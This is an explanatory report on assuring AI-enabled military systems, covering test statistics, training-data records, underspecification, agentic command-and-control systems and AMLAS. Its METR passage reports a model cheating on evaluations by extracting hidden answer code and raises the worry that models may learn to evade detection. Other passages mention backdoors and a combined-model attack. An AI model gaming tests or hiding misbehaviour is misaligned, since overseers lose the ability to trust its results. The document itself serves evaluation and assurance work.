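# Development-process evidence in the assurance of AI-enabled defence systems

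## What is being assured, and what counts as process evidence?

An AI-enabled defence system is military equipment or software in which at least one function depends on artificial intelligence. Today that mostly means machine learning, in which developers fit a model to a large set of examples until its outputs match the ones they want, instead of writing out rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive for AI across British defence, characterises AI only loosely, as machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence, because the ministry thinks no single definition suits every use. The model is one part of a larger system that includes cameras, radios, ordinary software and the people who use it, and the armed forces field the whole system.

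Target-cueing software points out objects in surveillance imagery to an operator. Navigation software plans a route for an uncrewed vehicle. Decision-support software proposes courses of action to a headquarters, or works out which supplies should go where. The ministry separates machines that move, which it calls robotic and autonomous systems, from digital systems, which give information to a person or another system. It warns that mistakes in digital systems can be harder to notice, because a plausible wrong answer can lead an operator to a poor decision without any visible failure.

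Armies are buying such systems now. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme to help British forces find and strike targets faster, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). Critics of the programme expect faster targeting to kill more civilians, and they can point to a US strike on a school in the Iran war. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly using out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it missed the error.

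The risk owner decides whether the remaining risk of such a system is acceptable, and answers for that decision. The Ministry of Defence gives risk owners no scale of dependability, so they must judge for themselves, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence justifies as much confidence as users will need to place in it. The greater the ethical risk that remains after precautions, the more senior the approver must be. Projects rated minor or moderate are approved within the part of the ministry that runs them, while the gravest go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. Each major organisation in the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees compliance with its ethical principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). Most of these people did not build the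 system and will not test it, so they decide on evidence that others bring them.

### A detector for drone video

In an invented example, a detector marks military vehicles in drone video for a human operator. Its future users worry most that it will mark an ambulance as a military vehicle, so the requirement allows this error in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one occasion on which an ambulance comes into view, however many frames of video it appears in. Testers have run the detector on 600 independent encounters, and it has not made this error. None of the test footage shows snow.

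A risk owner could reasonably find this encouraging, but 600 clean encounters are too few to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000 with much confidence, and they leave the detector's behaviour in snow unknown. That gap matters if snow falls within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of terrain, weather, sensors, targets and threats in which the system is meant to work. More testing would help if testers can film several hundred more ambulances, some of them in snow. The alternative is to consider what else is known about the detector, much of which concerns how the developers made it.

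### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is fit for its intended use, though writers disagree about whether the word should name the work or its result. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) at the US Defense Department's AI office and two research organisations, uses it for the result: the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do what its owners intend, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risk. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, by Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), uses it for a process that runs through every stage of development, and also requires the outcome to be explainable to a layman, unbiased and fair. The narrower definition is easier to use when deciding whether to field a system, though the extra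 requirements may all be desirable. Under the broader definition, a detector that never mistook an ambulance for a target could fail because nobody can explain its outputs to a layman.

The best plain introduction is *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Dstl states that assurance guarantees nothing. It ties the amount of assurance a system needs to the likelihood and consequences of failure, and to exposure, meaning how many copies are in use and for how long. For example, a detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly mark about one ambulance a century on a single drone that meets ten a year, but about five a year across a fleet that meets five thousand.

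An assurance case sets all this out for the person deciding. It consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. When the claims are about safety, it is called a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that in Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before they can be approved. For the detector, one claim would be that within its ODD it marks ambulances no more often than the limit allows. The evidence would include the report on the 600 encounters. The argument has to explain why that report is a reason to believe the claim. It must show that the test encounters resemble the ones the detector will meet in service, that whoever checked the results knew which vehicles really were ambulances, and that the model that passed the test is the one that flies.

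Each of those statements is a further claim that needs its own evidence, so a case has a few broad claims at the top, supported by many smaller ones.

The broadest claim in Kapusta and colleagues' account is that the system achieves its intended outcomes and brings no unacceptable risk. Both requirements are needed because a detector that never marked anything would never mistake an ambulance for a military vehicle. The detector's case therefore needs one branch showing that it stays within the limit on ambulance errors and another showing that it finds military vehicles. Dstl adds that whoever builds the case should look for evidence against it by trying to make the system misbehave, and that if they find none, they probably have not looked hard enough.

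### Process, artefact and behaviour

Dstl divides assurance into two approaches, one based on process and the other on the product, and expects a case to draw on both.

Process-based assurance bases confidence in a system on how people developed it. It requires evidence that the development processes consistently produce well-engineered results and that the developers followed them. The second requirement is easy to forget when the written procedure looks impressive. Dstl also counts a supplier's track record and accreditation to professional standards as evidence, but says they provide only "limited" assurance. That seems right, because they are facts about the firm's other work.

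Product-based assurance bases confidence on the finished item, often through testing and evaluation. Dstl thinks this can yield high-quality information, though possibly limited in scope and time. Some of the testing may have to wait for a final product. Kapusta and colleagues also point out that testing a learned system can require more data than is feasible to collect.

Process evidence, then, is evidence about how people specified, built, trained, checked and changed a system. For the detector it would include:

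- the written requirement and the ODD;
- the provenance of the video, meaning its recorded origin and handling, down to who labelled which vehicle;
- notes on why the developers chose one model over another;
- configuration management records, which show which versions of data, code, model and hardware make up the system that the testers assessed;
- an outside auditor's report on any of these.

Behavioural evidence comes from running the system, or part of it, in tests, simulation, trials or service. A single test produces both behavioural and process evidence. For example, the detector's record of no ambulance errors in 600 encounters is behavioural evidence, while the fact that a separate team ran the test on footage the developers had never seen is process evidence.

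Dstl's word "product" covers more than behaviour, though. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes arguments based on compliance with a standard or other guidance from arguments based on a technical understanding of how the design controls risk. Engineers can gain that understanding without running the system. Evidence can therefore also come from inspecting the finished artefact, which falls between process evidence and behavioural evidence. Engineers might analyse the source code for faults, or search the trained model for a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker can plant by altering a small amount of training data and that appears only in very specific circumstances. Testing the system in six hundred encounters with ordinary ambulances would be unlikely to reveal one. Inspection and behavioural testing can overlap.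 The Ministry of Defence suggests, for instance, that developers report how much of a model's internal structure their tests have exercised, and to measure that an engineer has to run the model while looking inside it.

Inspection can reveal a lot about conventional software. Engineers break a requirement down into finer requirements and then into code, and a reviewer can trace the steps in either direction. The ministry warns that in machine learning this tracing often fails at the level of detailed requirements. The detector's model contains no line of code specifying that ambulances are not military vehicles. The developers had labelled pictures instead, and Dstl therefore describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements.

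This shifts the boundary between what a system is and how people made it. To learn what the developers required of the detector, a reviewer has to look at its training data. Counting the ambulances in that data means inspecting an artefact, but the reviewer needs a record of the work to find out where the pictures came from, whether several people labelled them independently, and why someone changed a batch of labels. Reviewers can sometimes assess ordinary code without such a record, but they have much less other evidence to rely on when they assess a trained model.

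### The two jobs of process evidence

Process evidence can enter an assurance case in two different places, and it does a different job in each.

Used directly, process evidence supports a claim about the system itself, that it is safe because its developers built it to standard X. This was long the normal way to justify safety. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, on bought-in digital devices, describes a tradition that treated compliance with accepted practice as adequate safety. An assessor could establish compliance by reviewing the outputs of development or by relying on an existing certificate, for example to IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. Over two decades, practice has moved towards explicit claims, each supported by arguments and evidence, but the two approaches can coexist, and there is a case for using both for the most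 critical systems.

Whether the direct inference is sound is a matter of long dispute: Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, see a "large inductive gap" between a good process and the software integrity it is supposed to show, and *On Software Certification* finds it strange that regulators test baby walkers as products yet certify pacemakers largely by process. (Some claims do escape the difficulty because they are about the process, such as the claim that the developers obtained their data lawfully. There, process evidence is just the evidence.)

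In its supporting role, process evidence gives reason to trust other evidence. For example, a record that the testers kept the test set separate supports the test score. The Ministry of Defence asks for three separate datasets. The development team uses training data to produce the model and test data to judge when it has trained the model enough. A separate team then uses verification data to check the trained model independently. Dstl compares training and testing on the same data to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers.

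If the detector's developers had trained it on the 600 encounters, or had built forty versions and kept the one that did best on those encounters, the result would still be 0 errors in 600. It would be a worse guide to how the detector would handle the next ambulance, but nobody could tell that from the number alone. The risk owner also needs a record of what people did with the footage, or a witness to it.

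Other parts of the test result depend on the record in the same way. The 600 encounters are supposed to be independent, but a tester could also reach 600 by repeatedly filming six ambulances on one sunny afternoon, and only the collection log would show it. If a labeller mistook some ambulances for army lorries, a mark on one of them would have counted as a success. The developers may have retrained the model since the test. They may also have tested it on a large computer and then installed it on a small one that stores numbers less precisely, a difference Dstl wants the assurance case to consider. If some of the encounters were simulated, somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic enough for the purpose. Otherwise, as Dstl points out, the algorithm may be scoring well on the wrong task.

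A single document can do both jobs. The provenance log for the detector's video might show that the verification footage came from flights the developers never had access to, which would support the test result. The same log might show that the training footage included many vehicles in snow. That would do the direct job, by giving some reason to expect the detector to work in winter even though nobody has tested it in those conditions, but people disagree about how strong that reason is.

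The jobs also have different limits. Supporting evidence can, at best, justify counting all 600 encounters in the test. It cannot make them equivalent to 3,000 or show how the detector performs in snow, which the test did not include. Direct evidence is not limited in this way, which explains both why it appeals to a programme short of test data and why it attracts suspicion. However, supporting evidence does more damage when it turns out to be false. If the developers of the detector falsely claimed to follow a respected standard, the risk owner loses one reason for confidence but keeps the test result. If an auditor finds the verification footage in the training set, the risk owner loses the test result as well.

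## What do test results leave open?

Even if the records behind the detector's test are in perfect order and the risk owner can count all 600 encounters, a detector that does not meet the requirement would still have a fair chance of producing the same clean result.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

Let p be the probability that the detector marks an ambulance as a military vehicle in any one encounter. The probability that it avoids this error is 1 − p in a single encounter and (1 − p)^n over n independent encounters. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from the same model and adds its main condition, that p stays constant.

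A detector with exactly the permitted error rate, 0.001 per encounter, has about a 55% chance (0.999^600) of completing 600 encounters without an error. A detector with twice that error rate has a 30% chance.

Testers deal with this by deciding beforehand how often they are willing to pass a detector that is no better than the limit. They usually choose 5%, so they need an n large enough that (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which for p = 0.001 comes to 2,995 encounters. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n must be at least roughly 3/p. By this rule, 600 clean encounters support a limit of 3/600, or 1 in 200, which is five times looser than the required 1 in 1,000.

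This is called 95% confidence because a detector at the limit or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular detector is within the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a detector was to be good before it was tested.

A good detector can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than the requirement, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without an error. Testers can plan to allow one error, but the test then needs about 4,700 encounters. If the developers respond to an error by retraining the model, they have a new model that has not been tested on any encounters. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that a fix to ordinary software can likewise introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only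 way to gain confidence in the fix from the software's behaviour is another long run without failures.

### Very low failure rates

Filming three thousand encounters would be expensive, but an army could do it. If the ministry wanted no more than one wrongly marked ambulance per decade across a fleet that meets 5,000 ambulances a year, the limit would be 1 in 50,000. The test would then need about 150,000 error-free encounters, which is as many as the fleet would meet in 30 years.

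Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years. A sound estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

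As programmers remove faults, the failure rate falls, and a reliability growth model extrapolates that trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. The projected trend reaches the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would take about 340,000 years. Programmers find the most frequent faults early, leaving those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

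Majority voting among three detector models, each trained by a different team, looks more promising, but testing it would take as many encounters as before. If each model wrongly marked 1 ambulance in 100, and their errors were independent, at least two would make the mistake together in only about 1 encounter in 3,300. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. For example, an ambulance half hidden by trees is hard for all three models. Testers therefore have to look for joint errors directly to show that they are rare.

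Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it no more than an even chance of running for another t. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further 9,000 is 10%. Anyone who claims more must have had high prior confidence, meaning that they thought the claim probable before counting the test results. In one of their examples, an assessor who will test a program for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million, essentially has to believe that conclusion at the outset.

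*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against the system's own faults. Testing can demonstrate the detector's target of 1 in 1,000, at least for the conditions in which the testers can film.

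### The missing snow

These calculations all assume that p is the same in the test as in service. Littlewood and Strigini therefore require test cases that are statistically representative of use. They add that nobody knows how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because nobody has a measure of how demanding an environment is.

Suppose a fifth of the ambulances the detector meets in service are in snow, and it marks 1 in 50 of those as a military vehicle. Even if it never makes this error in clear weather, its overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.02, or 1 in 250, which is four times the limit. Testers could film 30,000 encounters in clear weather without learning anything about the error rate in snow.

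Adding snow in the right proportion would correct the average error rate, but the rate in snow could still be far above the limit. If only 1% of encounters happen in snow, the detector could get 1 in 20 of those wrong and still contribute just half of the permitted errors. The average could be acceptable while ambulance crews in the mountains faced fifty times the stated risk. The requirement therefore has to specify whether the limit applies on average or in every condition. Applying it in every condition requires many more tests. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two cameras make 24 combinations, and 3,000 clean encounters in each makes 72,000.

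Engineers in other fields can test a part under more stress than it will meet in use and, if it survives, trust it under less. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference depends on continuity, meaning that small changes in conditions produce small changes in behaviour, and that software generally lacks this continuity. For example, a detector that works in a blizzard may still fail in a thin covering of snow that hides the red cross on a roof.

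Enemy behaviour is harder to test for than weather. Testers can estimate how often it snows and include snow at that rate in their tests, but an enemy who learns what the detector responds to can send out decoys or move troops in civilian vans. Ambulance crews may also change their habits, for instance by hanging camouflage nets over their vehicles once they know that drones are searching for targets. Footage of last year's behaviour, however much testers collect, is therefore not a random sample of next year's. Testers can list enemy tactics in the ODD and test against them, which gives the risk owner a claim about those tactics but leaves open how long the enemy will keep using them.

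### Models with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found little support for the idea that a high score on familiar data is a sign of general quality. The model that scores best on ordinary footage may therefore not be the best in snow. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently in other conditions.

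Their main experiment on images was simple. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs with the same settings, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made during training. On the ordinary test all 50 models scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then degraded the test photographs. On heavily pixelated ones average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, 24 times as wide as before. A model's score on the ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its score on the degraded ones. (The benchmark they used includes simulated snow, but the accuracies they tabulate cover pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness.)

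A larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images, did much better on average. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was 55.5%. But accuracy still varied between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

In the case closest to the drone, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. They tested the copies on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the copies differed more on that camera than on the standard test. They also compared the probabilities given by two of the copies with the actual rate of disease. The two copies matched that rate almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed on the unfamiliar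 one. An army that fits a new camera to its drones would be in a similar position.

The fall in average accuracy is far larger than the differences between copies, so unfamiliar conditions are the main danger for a risk owner. Underspecification makes it harder to predict how badly a particular model will cope with them. The models are from 2020, so the developers of a current detector would have to measure the size of the effect in their own system. They could do so at fairly low cost by training ten copies and comparing them on whatever snow footage they can find, even if there is too little to establish an error rate.

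Underspecification also limits process evidence. The 50 classifiers were trained with the same data and settings, so their development records differed only in the seed. An auditor could not have told from those records which copy would do best on pixelated photographs. If the detector's developers retrain it on the same footage, the new model may match the old one on all 600 encounters and still behave differently in snow.

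### Systems that choose their own steps

The detector only marks vehicles in video. Armed forces are also acquiring agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and decide which sources to consult and which software tools to use. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines whether existing methods can test such systems rigorously.

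One study screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. It identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and argues that agentic systems weaken all eight.

| Testers assume that | An agentic system |
|---|---|
| they can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | makes up actions as it goes, so two cases that look alike can have very different consequences |
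| they know its inputs in advance | decides during the run which sources to query |
| it connects to a fixed set of tools and systems | can gain tools and further agents after approval |
| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | carries early differences forward into later steps, and may remember earlier runs |
| results stay valid until someone declares a change | changes as its memory fills, under the same version number |
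| its objective stays fixed | reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | passes free text between agents, so each one's input depends on what another happened to write |
| an operator can follow what it does and step in | may act too fast, or on too many things at once, for one person to follow |

The rule for failure-free tests assumes stable, independent trials. In *Testing Military Systems enabled by Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the Australian officer Young (2024) names varying responses across successive trials as the new challenge for military testers. Variation alone does not invalidate the rule, which already treats the outcome of each encounter as a matter of chance. But if the agent has memory, so that run 40 changes how it behaves in run 41, the failure probability p is no longer constant, and the formula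 cannot be used to interpret 3,000 clean runs.

One scenario in Richard and colleagues' review shows how a system's behaviour could change after testing without anyone noticing. An agent maintains the picture of ships around a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. The information it retains affects its later behaviour, but because nobody has installed new software, nothing in current practice triggers a retest.

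Testing the parts of a system separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from each of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using them in combination. A deliberate attack on two models is quite different from many agents cooperating in a headquarters, but the experiment shows that models that test as safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

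Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agentic system will behave dependably in command and control. They think narrower claims could be supported if the methods behind them mature. An assurance case might claim that the agent is fit for one role, such as suggesting supply routes in a stated theatre. Car makers already limit their claims this way by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), but they can list roads, speeds and weather in advance, and the conditions of a contested battlefield are hard to list.

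A case might also claim that testers can recognise a bad plan by checking each step the agent took, even when the final answer looks acceptable. Doing this at scale probably means using another AI model as the judge, and such judges can be wrong. In one study the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges for exploration and triage, but not for certification.

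Software that blocks forbidden actions supports stronger claims. It can check a rule such as "no tasking order without an officer's approval" when the agent tries to act, whatever reasoning led to the action. This works only for rules precise enough to program, which excludes "support the commander's intent". Finally, testers can run the agent many times on the same task, with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed, and claim that its behaviour varies only within a declared range. The agent's memory will grow in service, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring it there. Richard and colleagues want test results to have expiry conditions and any remaining uncertainty to have a named owner.

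The review inferred the strain on test methods from documents and did not test any agents, a weakness it acknowledges. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The review also excludes classical machine learning, so it does not cover a frozen detector on its own, but it would cover the same detector used as a tool by an agent that chose where to send the drones.

Two months before the review appeared, METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, encountered this kind of difficulty in a civilian evaluation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested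 with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The standard method counts them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The suite was also limited in measuring long time horizons, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Testers of a military agent would need to decide how to count cheating before they saw the results, and they could apply that decision only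 to the cheating they detected.

METR still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. In judging the model's conduct, METR drew on how OpenAI works. It took some comfort that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, monitored its internal use of the model, and not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether that has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

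## What process evidence does a machine-learning system produce, and how is it checked?

An outsider with access to a developer's internal systems can inspect only the records the developer kept. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out which records to keep for a trained model. The AMLAS method divides development into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. For each stage, the guidance lists the artefacts, meaning the documents, datasets and results that developers use or produce.

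Each stage also has a template for part of a safety case, with blanks for the developers' own artefacts. A training log therefore has to support a particular claim, and a checker can assess whether it does, not just whether the log exists.

The method suits models like the detector, which developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Its creators did not design it for large language models. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, count Dstl's introductory guide among the guidance AMLAS has supported. They also admit some basic questions remain open, including how to set precise safety metrics and justify data requirements.

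### Scoping and safety requirements

Scoping starts from a hazard analysis of the whole system. For the detector, safety engineers would trace how a wrong mark on the screen could lead, through an operator who trusts it, to an attack on an ambulance. They also describe the system and its surroundings, then decide how much of the risk the model has to control. If another sensor or an attentive operator would catch some of the wrong marks, the requirement on the model can be looser.

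A checker should examine that last step closely, because an operator watching four video feeds may catch very little. Hawkins and colleagues also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output. The AMLAS template records the assumption that the wider safety process identified the correct requirements, so the checker has to go to that process for evidence that the hazard analysis is right.

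In the next stage, developers turn the safety requirements into numbers they can measure on a model. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a self-driving car has to recognise stop signs. The car's camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers work out how many detections the car needs to stop in time. From this, they require the model to detect the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

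The detector needs a similar conversion, because its limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to encounters, while the model processes frames. Suppose an ambulance stays in view for 100 frames and one wrong frame puts a mark on the operator's screen. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 frames would then be low enough, since the chance of at least one wrong frame in an encounter cannot exceed 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. A higher error rate might be acceptable if the wrong frames tend to fall in the same few encounters, or if the software waits for several frames to agree before it shows a mark. The requirements document should give this reasoning so that a checker can redo the calculation and ask where the figure of 100 frames came from.

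The choice of metric needs the same scrutiny. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a single score that reflects missed signs, false alarms and position errors, and require at least 0.90. They accept that the developers must then show that a model above this threshold also meets the original safety requirements. That could be difficult for the detector, because if ambulances are only one of ten kinds of vehicle in the data, a model could score well on average while making far too many of the errors its users most fear.

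Developers can have experts review the requirements, or simulate a system that only just meets them and see whether anything dangerous happens. The results support the claim that the numbers in the requirements match what the safety engineers meant.

### Data management

In AMLAS, the data specification covers four properties. Relevant data resemble the inputs the system will receive in service, complete data cover all the conditions on the developers' list, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough examples of each class. The developers write a report explaining why data that meet the specification would be good enough to train a safe model. They also keep a log of how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and check the finished datasets against the specification.

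In the stop-sign example, this check reveals two problems. The pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. There are also too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

The labelling record should show who labelled each picture and how they settled disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors with labels that three specialists had reached by adjudication than with labels from their majority vote. A checker can test the labels by having someone else relabel a random sample. As with error-free encounters, if 300 labels contain no mistakes, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 are wrong. The sample should come from pictures of ambulances, because a random sample of all the footage might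 contain hardly any.

### Finding the missing snow

Suppose the detector's ODD includes snow. Its data specification might then require at least 300 training encounters with ambulances in each of four kinds of weather, and a weather tag on every clip. The justification report would have to explain why 300 is enough. To see whether the developers met the requirement, a checker needs a table of what they collected, sorted by tag:

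| Weather | Training encounters required | Training encounters collected | Verification encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 2,140 | 431 |
| Rain | 300 | 655 | 122 |
| Fog | 300 | 318 | 47 |
| Snow | 300 | 14 | 0 |

The last column adds up to the 600 clean encounters and shows that none of them can support a claim about snow. The checker should also open the 14 training clips, because they may all come from one flight that circled one parked ambulance. The tags could be wrong, but each clip should have a date and a location, which the checker can compare with weather records made independently of the supplier.

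The gap is visible in the table only because the table has a row for snow. Paterson and colleagues' list of conditions for the stop-sign detector includes rain, fog, glare, lighting, and damaged or partly hidden signs, but not snow, so a dataset could satisfy the whole list without containing a single snowy picture. (An example in the earlier guidance, by many of the same people, includes both light and heavy snow.) A checker therefore has to start with the ODD, and preferably with people who have operated in the area, before turning to the developers' own list.

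With longer lists, the difficulty is the number of combinations. The earlier guidance lists 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will leave some combinations empty, but they want the developers to identify these gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

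Once the developers know that snow is missing, they can film some, or the armed forces can agree not to use the detector in it. If the developers generate synthetic snow footage instead, the table needs separate columns for real and synthetic footage, because software that whitens the ground in summer video could quickly fill the snow row. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a recorded justification that simulated conditions reflect real ones. It is hard to see how developers could justify this without some real snow footage for comparison.

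### Training, verification and deployment

During model learning, the developers keep a log of the type of model they chose, the settings they tried and the reasons for their decisions. The log supports claims that the model and the training method suit the safety requirements. A checker can use it to see how many candidate models the developers trained, and whether they chose between them using the internal test data, which is intended for that purpose under AMLAS, or the verification footage.

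The log should also record the detector's threshold, the level of confidence at which it marks a vehicle. Raising the threshold should reduce errors on ambulances, but it will also make the detector miss more military vehicles. The checker needs to confirm that the fielded detector uses the same threshold the testers used. Developers often begin with a model already trained for another purpose, as Paterson and colleagues do in their example with a model from a self-driving truck. The log then also has to record where that model came from.

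A separate team verifies the model and logs its tests, the reasons for them and the steps it took to keep the test data from the developers. The results support the claim that the model meets each safety requirement on data that was not used to develop it.

Paterson and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic cases that might break the model, so its data will contain a higher proportion of hard cases than the model would meet in service. This is a good way to find faults, but the formula for error-free tests cannot be applied directly to the results. Before using the formula, a checker needs to know how the team selected its 600 encounters. If the team deliberately chose difficult ambulances, it should run a second test on a representative sample.

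Some teams also try to prove mathematically that small changes to a picture cannot change the model's answer. Such a proof may be valid but of little use to a risk owner. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee covering pixel changes of less than 0.06 gives a user little information about how the model will perform in rain.

Deployment produces a log of the developers' assumptions about hardware, sensors and surroundings, and the results of testing the model inside the complete system. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer stores the model's numbers at lower precision, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

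They also need a monitoring plan, which supports the claim that somebody will notice when an assumption fails and will know what to do. For the detector, the plan might include software that recognises snow and warns the operator that the system is outside its tested conditions. A checker can test this software by showing it snow. Other problems appear only when people review how the system works in practice. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly report a cancer while marking too little of the diseased tissue. Its designers had not identified that hazard and had to reconsider the original hazard analysis.

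Experience with AMLAS in defence is still limited. The conference talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), from the defence company Thales UK, describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and tightening it as the systems became more autonomous. The conference programme lists the methods used, including automatic monitoring of the system's health, but gives no results.

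### Strengths of check

Everything so far depends on whether the records are true. A checker can put more or less effort into verifying a claim, such as the claim that the developers did not train the detector on the verification footage.

| The checker | What this can reveal | What the checker can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| reads the supplier's statement | whether the supplier will vouch for the claim | any mistake or lie by the supplier |
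| reads the verification log | the procedure for keeping the footage separate | a failure to follow the procedure |
| inspects records that computers made automatically at the time | which accounts opened the footage, and which files each training run read | copies that somebody made outside the monitored system |
| compares the training and verification footage | clips that appear in both | clips that the developers removed from the training data before handing it over |

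The last two checks work best together. When training starts, a computer can calculate a hash of the whole dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single file. If the checker calculates the same hash from the data the supplier handed over, and the original record is genuine, nobody has removed or altered any of the data since training started.

A checker can usually test a claim best by repeating the step it describes. Recounting the snow clips or rerunning the verification test should give nearly the same result. Retraining the model is less conclusive, because the new copy may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers did. Retraining can show that the recorded recipe produces a detector of about the right quality, but it cannot prove that the developers followed that recipe. Repeating a step also cannot show whether a developer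 looked at the verification footage last March. The best evidence for that is probably an access log from that month.

Stronger checks also cost more. A checker can read a log in an afternoon, while retraining a large model may be far beyond the budget. It therefore makes sense to spend the most on checking the records that would do the most damage if they were false. For the detector, those include the records showing that the verification footage was kept separate.

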